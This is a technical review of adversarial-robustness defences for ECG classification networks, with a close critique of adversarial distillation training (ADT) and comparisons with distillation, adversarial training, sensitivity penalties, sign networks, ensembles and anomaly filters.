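Adversarial distillation training (ADT) first trains an ECG network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked recordings. It then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's class probabilities. Shao and colleagues introduced the method in 2022. When they ran SAP, the smooth gradient attack, directly against the second network, it labelled 82.7% of recordings correctly, compared with 42.6% for an undefended network. Almost all of this protection comes from training on attacked recordings, which is an older idea, and distillation adds about two percentage points. There are also some doubts about the test set.

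### Temperature and soft labels

Distillation began as a way to make networks smaller. A large network, the teacher, classifies the training data, and a small network, the student, learns to output the same probabilities, called soft labels. An ordinary "hard" label names only the correct class. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a badly written 7 that a teacher rates as 60% likely to be a 7 and 40% likely to be a 1. The soft label shows that this digit looks a lot like a 1, which the hard label leaves out.

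A teacher that is 99.99% sure of everything would give the student little of this extra information. Temperature, written T, solves the problem by dividing the logits before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

Suppose a network's logits are 4 for normal rhythm, 2 for other rhythms, 0 for atrial fibrillation and −1 for noise:

| Temperature | Normal | Other | Atrial fibrillation | Noise |
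|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 40.2% | 26.9% | 18.1% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 25.7% | 25.2% | 24.7% | 24.4% |

A higher temperature flattens the probabilities but never changes their order. Temperature 1 is the ordinary softmax.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues turned distillation into a defence by making the student the same size as the teacher. They train the first network at a high temperature and run it on the training data at that temperature. They then train a second network on the resulting probabilities, still at the same temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 when the second network goes into use.

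Their main argument concerns the gradient that attackers follow. If xⱼ is one value of the input, then

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · pᵢ · Σₖ pₖ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₖ/∂xⱼ)

For given logits, a higher temperature makes this gradient smaller. Papernot and colleagues expected the network's weights to preserve the low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but acknowledged that this needed further analysis.

Distillation looked very effective in its first tests. Papernot and colleagues took 100 images from each of two collections and tried to make the classifier assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values. Distillation at temperature 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

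### How the defence failed

The gradient argument assumes that the logits stay the same, but training can change them. To give the top class 86.2% at temperature 5, a network can make its logits five times as large, (20, 10, 0, −5), which cancels the division by T. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary digit network and to 482 in one distilled at temperature 100.

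Once the temperature is back at 1, the enlarged logits give the top class a probability of almost 1 for every input. Logits of (20, 10, 0, −5) give it 99.995%. At a hundred times the original size, (400, 200, 0, −100), the other classes share a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the software's 32-bit numbers and is rounded to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so an attack that follows it gets no direction in which to change the input.

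But multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the decision boundary stays the same. The attacker only needs to divide the logits by 100 before calculating the gradient. With this correction and two minor changes to the attack, Carlini and Wagner made a distilled network classify 96.4% of digits as the class they had chosen. Although they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, it also succeeded on 86% of digits against an undefended network.

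A few weeks later they published a longer study, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Their new attacks succeeded on every image they tried, and raising the temperature didn't increase the size of the change needed. They also built adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on a distilled one. Nearly all of these worked if the ordinary network misclassified them confidently enough. FGSM, the single-step attack, didn't work well on distilled networks even after the correction, and this remains unexplained.

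Carlini and Wagner write that distillation "has added almost no value", which is slightly too harsh. With distillation, the average L2 size of a successful change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on photographs. Brendel and colleagues found the same pattern with the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels and so isn't affected by vanishing gradients. Their reported medians imply that the L2 size grew by about 8% on digits and 52% on photographs. Still, a size of 0.60 on such a photograph means changing each value by only about 1% of the brightness range, and an attacker could always find a change that worked.

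Researchers call this kind of failure gradient masking. The defended network still has adversarial examples close to its inputs, but the usual attacks can't find them. Researchers therefore have to rule out masking before they can treat the scores of any later distillation defence as strong evidence of robustness.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training takes a more direct approach, described by a pair of nested optimisation problems:

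min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with size at most ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss for recording x with correct label y. In the outer problem, the defender chooses the network parameters θ to keep this worst-case loss low on average.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so adversarial training approximates it by running an attack such as PGD on every batch, against the network in its current state. The strength of this attack limits how robust the network can become, because the network doesn't learn to resist the worst perturbations if the attack misses them.

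Shao and colleagues use SAP for the inner problem. They also keep unaltered recordings in the training data, since those are what the classifier will normally see, and minimise

c · L(x_adv, y) + (1 − c) · L(x, y)

with c set to ½, so ordinary and attacked recordings count equally.

### The ADT algorithm

ADT applies this mixture twice, with soft labels in between. Let F be the first network and G the second. The cross-entropy loss H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ penalises the output q for differing from the target p.

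1. Take a batch of 16 recordings x with their correct labels y.
2. Attack the current version of F with five PGD steps and then five smoothed steps, which gives an altered copy x_adv of each recording.
3. Update F to reduce ½ · H(y, F(x)) + ½ · H(y, F(x_adv)).
4. Repeat until F has been through the training set 100 times.
5. Run F on the unaltered training recordings and save its probabilities F(x) as soft labels.
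6. Start G from scratch and train it for another 100 passes, building new altered copies against G and reducing ½ · H(F(x), G(x)) + ½ · H(F(x), G(x_adv)).
7. Discard F and use G.

(The printed algorithm refers to the hard-label loss in the second stage. This must be a slip, because the text defines the soft-label loss for it.)

In step 6, G learns to give an attacked recording the same probabilities that F gave the original. If F rated a recording 86.2% normal and 11.7% other, G minimises its loss by matching those figures, which puts a gap of 2 between the two logits. With a hard label, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so training would push G to become ever more confident. Shao and colleagues think that soft labels, such as F's probabilities, keep the network from overfitting.

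The finished classifier runs as fast as an undefended one, but training it takes a lot of computation. Each batch requires ten extra gradient calculations for the attack, and ADT trains two networks, so it needs about twice as much computation as adversarial training. Shao and colleagues list shorter training as a goal for future work.

### Results under attack

Shao and colleagues took the 13-layer network that Han and colleagues had attacked and trained it on the public recordings from the 2017 challenge. They trained it five times with each defence and averaged the results. The test attack used 20 PGD steps followed by 40 smoothed ones, more than the attack used in training.

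They tested each defence in two ways. In the replayed test, they built adversarial examples against undefended networks and then ran the defended networks on them. In the direct test, they attacked each defended network using its gradients, as an attacker with full access would.

| Training method | Accuracy, replayed SAP | Accuracy, direct SAP | F1, direct SAP | Accuracy, direct PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
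| No defence | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.284 | 39.1% |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8% | 50.8% | 0.340 | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 80.4% | 0.648 | 78.6% |
| ADT, attacks in first network only | 85.3% | 76.6% | 0.604 | 74.6% |
| ADT, attacks in second network only | 85.8% | 81.5% | 0.682 | 79.8% |
| ADT | 86.3% | 82.7% | 0.685 | 81.2% |

They also tested two methods that penalise sensitivity during training, Jacobian regularisation and noise-to-signal regularisation, and neither matched adversarial training under direct attack.

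Defensive distillation loses 26 points when the attacker uses the right gradients, while ADT loses fewer than four. These direct results matter more than those from replayed examples, against which defensive distillation appears to hold up reasonably well.

The reported drops imply that all the methods in the table scored 86–87% on unaltered recordings. This is surprising, because making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered data. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019), an 18-layer network scored 94.8% on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs after ordinary training and 76.5% after adversarial training. The ECG models may have kept their accuracy because the perturbations were easier to learn to ignore.

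ADT beats adversarial training by 2.3 points under direct SAP. The standard deviation between runs was about half a point for each method, so random variation in training doesn't explain the lead. But all the runs used the same test set, which had roughly 1,040 recordings, judging by the class sizes. The lead therefore amounts to about 24 recordings, and it might have been larger or smaller on a different test set.

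### Where the gain comes from

Adversarial training of the second network accounts for about 31 of the 32 percentage points that separate ADT from defensive distillation. Defensive distillation alone reaches 50.8%. Adding attacked recordings to the second network's training raises this to 81.5%, and adding them to the first network's training as well, which gives full ADT, raises it to 82.7%.

Adding attacked recordings only to the first network's training data still gives 76.6%, even though the second network, which classifies the patients' ECGs, never trains on any. Much of the first network's robustness evidently passes to the second through the soft labels. Goldblum and colleagues found the same with photographs. Their adversarially trained teacher classified 44.5% of attacked pictures correctly, and a student of the same design, trained only on unaltered pictures, classified 40.1% correctly.

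This transfer is unreliable, however. When Goldblum and colleagues used a much larger teacher that scored 45.8% under attack, its small student scored only 5.5%. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) concludes that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. It proposes making the student match the teacher's input gradients as well, and proves that under certain assumptions the student is then at least as robust as the teacher. A hospital that distilled a large ECG model into a small one by copying its outputs on clean recordings could therefore not count on keeping the large model's robustness.

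Adversarial training and the variant with attacks only in the second network differ just in the labels that the final network learns from, so comparing them isolates the effect of soft labels. Soft labels from an undefended teacher raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.5% and F1 from 0.648 to 0.682. Making the teacher robust too added 1.2 points of accuracy but only 0.003 of F1, and that F1 gain is well within the variation between runs. Soft labels seem to help a little with either teacher, but the case for training a robust teacher is weaker.

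### The gradient argument doesn't explain ADT

Shao and colleagues repeat the argument that a high temperature shrinks gradients, but their main results use temperature 1, where the factor 1/T is 1 and does not shrink them. Papernot and colleagues had already tried distillation at temperature 1, and their attack still succeeded in 91% of attempts on digits (95.9% without distillation) and 92.8% on photographs (87.9% without distillation).

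Training at temperature 1 creates no pressure to inflate the logits a hundredfold, so the flaw that made defensive distillation look strong shouldn't affect ADT's scores. Other forms of gradient masking could still affect them.

The temperature setting also affects the comparison with defensive distillation. Shao and colleagues say that they use temperature 1 when they give no value, so defensive distillation apparently ran at 1 too. The 50.8% therefore doesn't measure the high-temperature version that Papernot and colleagues recommended. That version might well have scored higher against an uncorrected SAP attack, but only because the gradients would have vanished.

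### The black-box test measures transfer

Shao and colleagues also ran the label-only Boundary Attack against their five undefended networks, producing between 250 and 300 adversarial recordings per network. They then tested the defended networks on these recordings. ADT classified 91.4% correctly, the variant with attacks only in the first network classified 91.6% correctly, and all the other defences scored between 88% and 90%.

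These figures are weak evidence of how ADT would fare against a black-box attacker who targets it directly. The Boundary Attack ends almost exactly on the decision boundary of the network it is attacking. Another network's boundary will be in a slightly different place, so the altered recording will often fall on the correct side of it. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, adversarial examples transferred reliably only when the first network misclassified them by a wide margin.

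Even an undefended network might do well on these recordings if it were trained from a different random start. Shao and colleagues don't report that control, so it isn't clear how much of the 91.4% comes from any defence. Defensive distillation scored 88.8% on the same test, although direct SAP cut its accuracy to about half. The replayed SAP test also lacks this control, because its undefended score comes from the networks used to build the examples.

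Shao and colleagues did not attack the defended networks directly because the Boundary Attack always ends with a wrong label, so every defended network would have zero accuracy. But accuracy is the wrong measure for such an attack. The useful measures are how close the attacker can get to the original recording and how many queries it takes. Brendel and colleagues had already used distance to test distilled image networks.

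Lam and colleagues' search reached an average distance of 10.86 on an undefended network. If the same search could get no lower than 30 against ADT, the altered traces would probably look wrong to a careful reader, and ADT would be a real obstacle. If it reached 12, ADT would provide little protection. The experiment needs only the existing method, the trained networks and some computing time.

### Copies in the test set

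To balance the classes, Shao and colleagues doubled the atrial fibrillation recordings and duplicated the noisy ones five times. According to their description, they did this before setting aside 10% of the data for testing. If the split was random, copies of the same recording ended up in both the test set and the remaining data.

With two copies of each atrial fibrillation recording, about 90% of those in the test set would have a duplicate in the training set. With five copies of each noisy recording, practically all the noisy test recordings would too. In total, about 276 of the roughly 1,040 test recordings, or more than a quarter, would have a duplicate in the training set.

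The overlap probably inflates the accuracy of all the methods, but especially adversarial training and ADT, because those networks also trained on SAP versions of the duplicated recordings, generated much as in the test attack. In the worst case, ADT classified all 276 duplicated recordings correctly under attack, and its accuracy on the rest was about 76% instead of 82.7%. The same assumption gives about 73% for adversarial training. Both figures are still far above the undefended 42.6%, so the overlap can't account for the whole benefit. It could easily account for part of the difference between ADT and adversarial training, though, if one of them memorised the copies better.

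Splitting the recordings first and duplicating only the training part would remove the problem.

### How strong was the attack?

SAP and PGD are supposed to keep every value within a fixed limit ε of the original recording. In the formulas that Shao and colleagues print, the limit applies to the difference from the previous step instead:

x′ᵢ = Clip(x′ᵢ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L)), within ε of x′ᵢ₋₁

With a step size α of 1 and a limit of 10, this clipping has no effect, because no single step can exceed 1. The 20 PGD steps and 40 smoothed steps in the main test could therefore move a value by as much as 60, six times the limit Han and colleagues used.

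The results suggest that the formula is a misprint and that the code limited the total change, though confirming this would require the code. Shao and colleagues varied ε from 5 to 25 in a 20-step PGD attack, and accuracy fell at first and then levelled off. Under the printed formula, ε would have made no difference. A limit on the total change would explain the pattern, with accuracy levelling off by ε = 20 because twenty steps of size 1 can't go any further.

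The attack also did less damage than expected. Han and colleagues made their network misclassify 74% of the recordings it had originally classified correctly. Shao and colleagues attacked the same network design with the same numbers of steps, but it lost only 51% of its original accuracy. Accuracy varied across their undefended networks (the standard deviation was 7 points), so part of the difference may be chance. But if their version of SAP was weaker than the original, the defended networks' scores are too high as well.

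To check for this, Goldblum and colleagues tested their distilled image networks with 20 PGD steps, then with 1,000 steps, and then with 100 random starting points. One network's accuracy fell from 50.4% to 50.0% with the extra steps and to 50.3% with the extra starting points, so the shorter attack had already found nearly everything that PGD could find. Shao and colleagues varied the number of smoothed steps from 0 to 40 and saw little change after the first ten. This is reassuring, but the check is less thorough. They didn't try *ECGadv*, which has no fixed size limit, or an attack that changes the timing of the signal.

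### Robust distillation before and after ADT

ADT's second stage closely resembles the method that Goldblum and colleagues had published three years earlier, which Shao and colleagues don't cite. Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD) trains a student S to match a teacher T's output on the clean input, while an attacker perturbs the student's own input:

min over S of the average of [ α · t² · KL(S(x + δ), T(x)) + (1 − α) · L(S(x), y) ]

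Here KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, t is the temperature, and α balances copying the teacher against fitting the true labels. Goldblum and colleagues mostly set α to 1, which leaves only the first term. ADT differs by giving half the weight to unaltered recordings, using smoothed perturbations and keeping the temperature at 1.

ADT's gain of 2.3 points also falls between the two gains that Goldblum and colleagues found when they distilled adversarially trained networks into others of the same design. Accuracy under attack rose from 44.5% to 51.2% for one design and from 46.9% to 48.0% for a smaller one. Because a different team found the effect on different data, it is more believable that the soft labels help.

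In one of their side experiments, adding a term that made the student copy the teacher on clean pictures raised ordinary accuracy slightly but sharply reduced robustness. ADT's second stage contains such a term, with half the total weight. Reducing that weight might make ADT more robust, but Shao and colleagues didn't vary it.

*Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), a later study on images, finds that a more robust teacher doesn't necessarily produce a more robust student. The student's robustness depends more on how many of the adversarial examples built against it also fool the teacher, and the proposed method gives those examples extra weight. ADT's two networks have the same design and train against the same attack, so they may share many adversarial examples, which anyone with both networks could count.

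Distillation has also worked on one-dimensional signals outside medicine. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) trains small networks to identify types of radio transmission, using PGD examples and the attention maps of both teacher and student. The resulting network was more accurate under attack, and an attacker would need more transmission power to fool it. It also had the smallest gradients of all the methods compared, though that alone would be weak evidence of robustness, because defensive distillation also produced small gradients and was later broken.

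### Has anyone repeated the ECG result?

Wong, Nerbonne and Zhang (2023) ran the closest experiment by another team, in *Ultra-Efficient Edge Cardiac Disease Detection Towards Real-Time Precision Health*. They wanted a heartbeat classifier small enough for a wearable device, so they used an ARD-style loss to distil a network of 214,277 parameters into one about 45 times smaller. They trained and tested it on MIT-BIH heartbeats, with perturbations of up to 0.03.

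Under attack, the small network classified 96.0% of heartbeats correctly, while a student distilled without adversarial examples misclassified many of them. The average F1 over the five classes was much lower, at 0.734, because normal beats dominate the dataset and the network did badly on the rarest class. Wong and colleagues also don't say whether they split the training and test data by person. If they didn't, the network was trained on other heartbeats from the same people it was tested on.

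Their experiment supports the idea that a distilled ECG network can be robust. It doesn't confirm ADT's advantage, because they report no results for a network of the same size with adversarial training alone, so it's unclear how much the teacher contributed.

No independent test of ADT seems to have appeared in 2025, though this is less certain for 2026. Recent ECG researchers have instead built on the more productive half of ADT, training on adversarial examples. Yang and colleagues do this mainly to improve diagnosis when data are scarce. Jia and Liao also include universal perturbations and report that this gave the best defence in their clinical setting. A convincing replication of ADT would compare it with adversarial training using the same amount of computation, on recordings split by patient, and would run the Boundary Attack against both networks.

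## How do other defences compare?

Besides training an ECG network on attacked recordings, developers can penalise its sensitivity to small input changes, change its design, screen recordings before it classifies them, or average its outputs over many noisy copies of each recording. Most of these defences help against the attacks their developers tried, but few developers have tried an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and run against the defended model.

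Percentages in this table are accuracies unless the cell gives another measure:

| Defence | Data | Test | Comparison network | Defended network | How far the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty | CPSC2018 | PGD, limit 0.01 | 0% | 68% | uses the network's gradients |
| Noise-to-signal penalty | CPSC2018 | PGD, limit 0.01 | 0% | 67% | uses the network's gradients |
| Lipschitz limit with channel suppression | CPSC2018 | repeated FGSM with momentum, limit 0.01 | not given | 61% | uses the network's gradients |
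| Sign-activation networks | MIT-BIH | HopSkipJump | L2 size needed: 0.22 | L2 size needed: 0.35–0.39 | needs no gradients |
| Decorrelated ensemble | 2017 recordings | SAP, limit 50 | 3%, with 17% of errors flagged | 4%, with 67% of errors flagged | targets every network, but not the alarm |
| ECG-ATK-GAN | MIT-BIH | HopSkipJump, no stated limit | 68–71% | 72% | needs no gradients |
| Anomaly filter | PTB-XL | noise and unseen diseases | classifier alone | up to 21 points better | no attack |
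| Denoising | PTB-XL | SAP | F1 0.532 | F1 0.384 | not stated |
| Randomised smoothing | PTB-XL | SAP | F1 0.532 | F1 0.632 | not stated |
| CPR | PTB-XL | SAP | F1 0.532 | F1 0.632 | not stated |
| Adversarial training | PTB-XL | SAP | F1 0.532 | F1 0.712 | not stated |

The studies used different recordings, networks and size limits, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a better defence. Figures can be compared directly only within the first two rows, which share a set-up, and within the last four, which share another.

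### Hidden gradients

Hidden gradients, also called gradient masking, made defensive distillation look strong and can do the same for other defences.

The linear classifier with 9,000 inputs favours "normal" by a logit difference of 2, which an attacker can reduce to zero by moving every value by just over 0.021 in the right direction. If the developer rounds the difference to the nearest whole number before the softmax, a tiny change to the recording doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The classifier appears perfectly robust. But if the attacker moves every value by 0.027, the difference falls to −0.56, which rounds to −1, and the label flips.

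Added randomness and layers that respond only to their largest input can also make a model's gradients less useful to an attacker. Wiedeman and Wang note that early defences of this type worked only against weak attackers.

A hard-label attack exposes the problem because it uses only the network's predicted labels, not its gradients, and rounding barely moves the point where the label changes. Someone who has the network's parameters can also read its labels, so if a white-box attack does worse than a hard-label one under the same limit on perturbation size, the white-box attack isn't working properly.

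Readers can spot two other warning signs without an extra experiment. Accuracy under attack shouldn't rise with the size limit, because a larger limit still allows every change that a smaller one did. It also shouldn't exceed accuracy on unaltered recordings, since the attacker could always leave the recording alone.

Hard-label tests can mislead too. If HopSkipJump stops too early, the change needed to fool the network will look larger than it really is.

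### Penalising sensitivity

The Jacobian of a network lists how strongly each input value affects each logit. Jacobian regularisation adds the overall size of this list to the training loss:

L(x, y) + (λ/NK) · √(Σ (∂zₖ/∂x_d)²)

The sum covers all N recordings in a batch, all K classes and all input values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ma and Liang's 2020 study, *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG*, compares this method with their noise-to-signal penalty, which uses a different loss:

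(z_y − 1)² + Σ zᵢ² + Σ max(0, 1 − z_y + zᵢ) + β · log(R + 1)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and the sums cover the other classes. The squared terms pull the correct logit towards 1 and the rest towards 0, while the third term penalises a lead of less than 1. R is Ma and Liang's measure of vulnerability, ‖w‖₁ · ε / |z_y|. The last two terms apply only to recordings that the network already classifies correctly.

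If a network halves all its logits, its Jacobian penalty also halves, although the decision boundary hasn't moved. The ordinary loss term in Jacobian regularisation discourages this but doesn't rule it out. R stays the same because it divides by the logit, which shrinks together with the weights.

Ma and Liang tested both penalties on 450 recordings from CPSC2018, 50 from each of nine classes. They scaled each lead so that its largest peak had a size of 1, and ran 100 steps of PGD directly against each trained network. The undefended network's accuracy fell from 80% to 27% with perturbations limited to 0.003, and to zero at 0.01. At 0.01, the two penalised networks and an adversarially trained one scored between 64% and 68%. That four-point gap is only 18 recordings, too few to show which of the three is best.

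These results show no sign of gradient masking. The accuracy of the penalised networks fell steadily to 4–6% as the perturbation limit grew to 0.1, which is expected when an attack works. A hard-label attack would still have been a useful check.

The results of adversarial training depended heavily on the perturbation limit used in training. Raising the limit from 0.01 to 0.05 increased accuracy against attacks of size 0.05 from 7% to 40%, but reduced accuracy on unaltered recordings from 83% to 73%. The adversarially trained networks also performed poorly under random noise, while the network with the noise-to-signal penalty lost almost no accuracy until the noise exceeded 0.2. This is a practical advantage for devices used at home, where random noise is much more common than deliberate attacks.

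Neither the noise-to-signal penalty nor the Jacobian penalty takes less computing time than adversarial training. Ma and Liang (2021) report training times on CPSC2018 of about 2 hours for an undefended network, 12 for the noise-to-signal penalty, 12 for adversarial training and 24 for the Jacobian penalty.

That study also uses SAP and the MIT-BIH heartbeats. It reports a composite score, the square root of the product of accuracy on unaltered signals and average accuracy across attack sizes, so a network with accuracies of 90% and 40% would score 60%. Under SAP, the study's convolutional network scored 91.0% with the noise-to-signal penalty, 87.5% with adversarial training, 82.9% with the Jacobian penalty and 56.2% with no defence. On the 2017 recordings, however, Shao and colleagues found that adversarial training beat both penalties. The data and attack settings differed, and each team's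 method came first in its own experiment, so I'd want a third team's results before choosing between them.

### Adversarial training without an attacker

Adversarial training can also help a network learn from a small dataset. In a 2025 study of weak pumping in children's hearts, Yang and colleagues had 124,265 training ECGs from a large American children's hospital. They also trained on a random tenth of these to imitate a smaller hospital. At each training iteration, they made adversarial versions of the 30% of recordings about which the model was least certain.

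The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For detecting an ejection fraction of 40% or less, a conventionally trained model had an AUC of 0.94 with all the training data and 0.88 with a tenth of it. Adversarial training on the smaller dataset brought the AUC to within 0.03 of the model trained on all the data. Among children with pacemakers, whose ECGs are unusual and scarce, it raised the AUC for severely weak pumping from 0.59 to 0.67, close to the 0.69 that the conventional model reached with all the data.

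With the full training set, there was little or no gain. All these scores are for unaltered ECGs, so "robust" in the paper's title refers to scarce data and unusual patients. The results give hospitals a reason to use adversarial training even if they don't expect an attack, but they don't measure how well the model would resist one.

### Limits built into the network

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, changed the network itself. (This is a different Chen from those of *ECGadv* and HopSkipJump.) Their network, CASLCNet, turns an ECG into 512 channels, each the output of one learned filter. They found that attacks activate channels that genuine recordings of the same class seldom activate. A small auxiliary classifier therefore learns a weight for how much each channel matters to each class, and the network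 turns down the channels with low weights. During training, the network uses the weights for the correct class. On a new recording, it uses the weights for the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts, so an attack that fools the auxiliary classifier can make the network turn down the wrong channels.

The last layers consist of distance neurons, which compute

u = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

One defence follows the convolutional layers with layers whose units each output a value u, the largest absolute difference between matching entries of the input x and a stored list w, plus a constant b. For x = (0.2, 0.5), w = (0, 0.1) and b = 0, the differences are 0.2 and 0.4, so u is 0.4. If no entry of x changes by more than 0.01, u can't change by more than 0.01 either, which gives these layers a Lipschitz constant of 1. But the convolutional layers before them have no such limit and can turn a tiny change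 in the ECG into a large one, so the design guarantees nothing about changes to the recording itself.

CASLCNet also trains on adversarial examples. On CPSC2018, its accuracy was 84.9% both on unaltered recordings and after 100 steps of PGD with a limit of 0.01. A related attack that repeats FGSM steps with momentum cut accuracy to 61.3% with the same limit and number of steps, although PGD is normally about as strong. Under SAP, accuracy even rose from 84.9% to 86.4% as the limit grew from zero to 0.1.

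Both patterns suggest hidden gradients, although Chen and colleagues treat the figures as evidence of robustness. One possible cause is that a distance neuron passes a gradient only to the input with the largest difference. Another is the switch between sets of channel weights. Hidden gradients seem less likely on MIT-BIH, where PGD did slightly more damage than the momentum attack and reduced accuracy to 23% at the largest limit. A hard-label attack, which doesn't use gradients, would help show whether the CPSC2018 network is robust.

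The comparison with other methods on CPSC2018 has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues report a composite score under PGD of 83.0% for their network, CASLCNet, and 47.0% for Ma and Liang's noise-to-signal penalty, over perturbation limits up to 0.1. Most of that range lies above 0.01, the level at which Ma and Liang think the changes become noticeable. If PGD fails against CASLCNet, the 83.0% is too high. The preprocessing may also differ. Chen and colleagues say they removed chest leads V3 to V6 because these can be calculated from the other leads, which is incorrect. Ma and Liang removed four limb leads, which can be calculated from the remaining two.

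### Networks with no gradient to follow

In *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020; not the team that studied children's hearts) used networks with no useful gradient. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the sum. A slight change to the ECG usually leaves every output the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

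One defence trains networks without gradients, which ordinary training needs. Its algorithm picks a few weights at random, nudges them up or down, and keeps changes that reduce the error on a sample of the training data. It trains 100 networks this way, and their majority vote decides the label.

Such a network is immune only to attacks that follow its own gradient, though Shao and colleagues call it immune to traditional white-box attacks in general. An attacker can still use the network's predicted labels alone or build the perturbation on a substitute network. Yang and colleagues therefore tested with HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, running it ten times on each heartbeat and recording the smallest change that altered the prediction.

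On 21 heartbeats from MIT-BIH, the average L2 size of that change was 0.35 for one version of the sign network and 0.39 for another, compared with 0.22 for ten convolutional networks voting together. On 37 heartbeats from another collection, PTB, it was 0.18 for the first version and 0.10 for the second, compared with 0.10 for the convolutional networks. The second version therefore did no better than the convolutional networks on PTB, and it needed a smaller change than a random forest, a much older kind of classifier (0.14).

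The sign networks were more robust but less accurate. On PTB, the convolutional networks classified 99.6% of unaltered heartbeats correctly, while the two sign networks classified 91.1% and 93.3% correctly. Yang and colleagues argue that larger perturbations are easier to notice, and print one heartbeat on which the attack on the sign networks left visible spikes. But HopSkipJump isn't designed to produce smooth perturbations. With a filter like the one Lam and colleagues used, a change of the same size might look much less suspicious.

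### Networks that disagree when they are wrong

Wiedeman and Wang tried to make several networks learn different patterns, so that one perturbation would be less likely to fool them all in the same way. After training the first network, they save the 64 features that its last hidden layer computes for each recording. While training the next one, they measure how well a linear formula can predict one network's features from the other's, and add a penalty:

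penalty = log(SS_total) − log(SS_residual) = −log(1 − R²)

SS_total is the total variation in the features, and SS_residual is the part that the formula fails to predict. R² is the share that the formula predicts (the R here is not the vulnerability ratio R). The penalty is 2.3 if the formula predicts 90% of the variation and 0.1 if it predicts 10%. The printed version adds a tiny constant inside each logarithm to avoid dividing by zero.

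The defence also splits the signal by frequency. One network receives the complete ECG, and the other two each receive a version filtered to keep only some of the frequencies. Each network takes nearly six hours to train without the decorrelation penalty, which adds about 10 minutes. The filtering adds no noticeable time.

On the 2017 recordings, the combined method barely improved accuracy under strong attack. Under SAP with a limit of 50, its accuracy was 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for an ordinary ensemble of three networks. But its networks disagreed more often when they were wrong, so disagreement flagged 67% of the errors, up from 17%, averaged over all alarm thresholds. An ensemble with extra adversarial training kept 59% accuracy, but disagreement flagged only 23% of its errors.

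Flagging errors is useful if a doctor is available to read the flagged recordings. Wiedeman and Wang simulated a clinic in which half the recordings were attacked and doctors read the recordings with the least certain predictions. The simulation assumed that the doctors were always right, and the combined method left fewer mistakes than an ordinary ensemble.

The attack was only partly adapted to the defence. It targeted all three networks in turn but wasn't designed to make them agree. An attacker who knew about the alarm could penalise disagreement in the loss and look for a change that makes all three networks wrong in the same way. This is the obvious next test, and the 67% may not hold under it.

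### Learning to recognise particular attacks

Hossain and colleagues built ECG-ATK-GAN from two networks that train against each other. A generator produces synthetic heartbeats, and a second network learns to tell them from real ones, detect attacked signals and classify beats by type. The training data include examples of all six attacks used in testing.

On MIT-BIH, reported accuracy was 98.1% to 98.8% under four white-box attacks, 93.0% under the Boundary Attack and 71.9% under HopSkipJump. Hidden gradients would produce this pattern, but so would two simpler causes. The HopSkipJump test may have been unfairly hard because its signals were so noisy. The white-box tests may have been too easy. Hossain and colleagues describe making the attacked training and test signals before combining the data for training, so the finished network may have been tested on attacks made against an earlier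 version of it.

The PTB results support the second explanation. One comparison network scored 79.8% on unaltered heartbeats and 84.1% under PGD, which shouldn't happen if PGD targets the finished network. On MIT-BIH, the three comparison networks scored between 68% and 71% under HopSkipJump, almost the same as ECG-ATK-GAN, which had a large lead over them against some familiar attacks.

### Screening the recording first

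Denoising software tries to remove the perturbation before the signal reaches the classifier. Jagged changes are relatively easy to remove because they don't look like an ECG. SAP was designed to avoid them, and software that removed every smooth bump would also remove P waves.

An anomaly filter rejects suspicious recordings and leaves the others unchanged. Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ECG Classification Robustness with Lightweight Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Filters*, compared six kinds small enough for a wearable device. The best overall, Deep SVDD, uses a network φ to turn each recording into a short list of numbers and trains it to place acceptable recordings close to a fixed centre c. A new recording's score is its squared distance from that centre:

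score(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

If the score exceeds a threshold, the device rejects the recording and doesn't run the classifier. Acceptable recordings include those showing diseases in the training data, so the filter shouldn't reject every recording of an abnormal heart.

The filter detected unusable signals with an area under the curve of 0.992. It was much worse at detecting diseases missing from its training data, scoring 0.798 for an enlarged heart muscle and 0.692 for heart attacks. In a simulation with both problems, the filter raised the share of correct outcomes by up to 21 percentage points, with justified rejections counted as correct.

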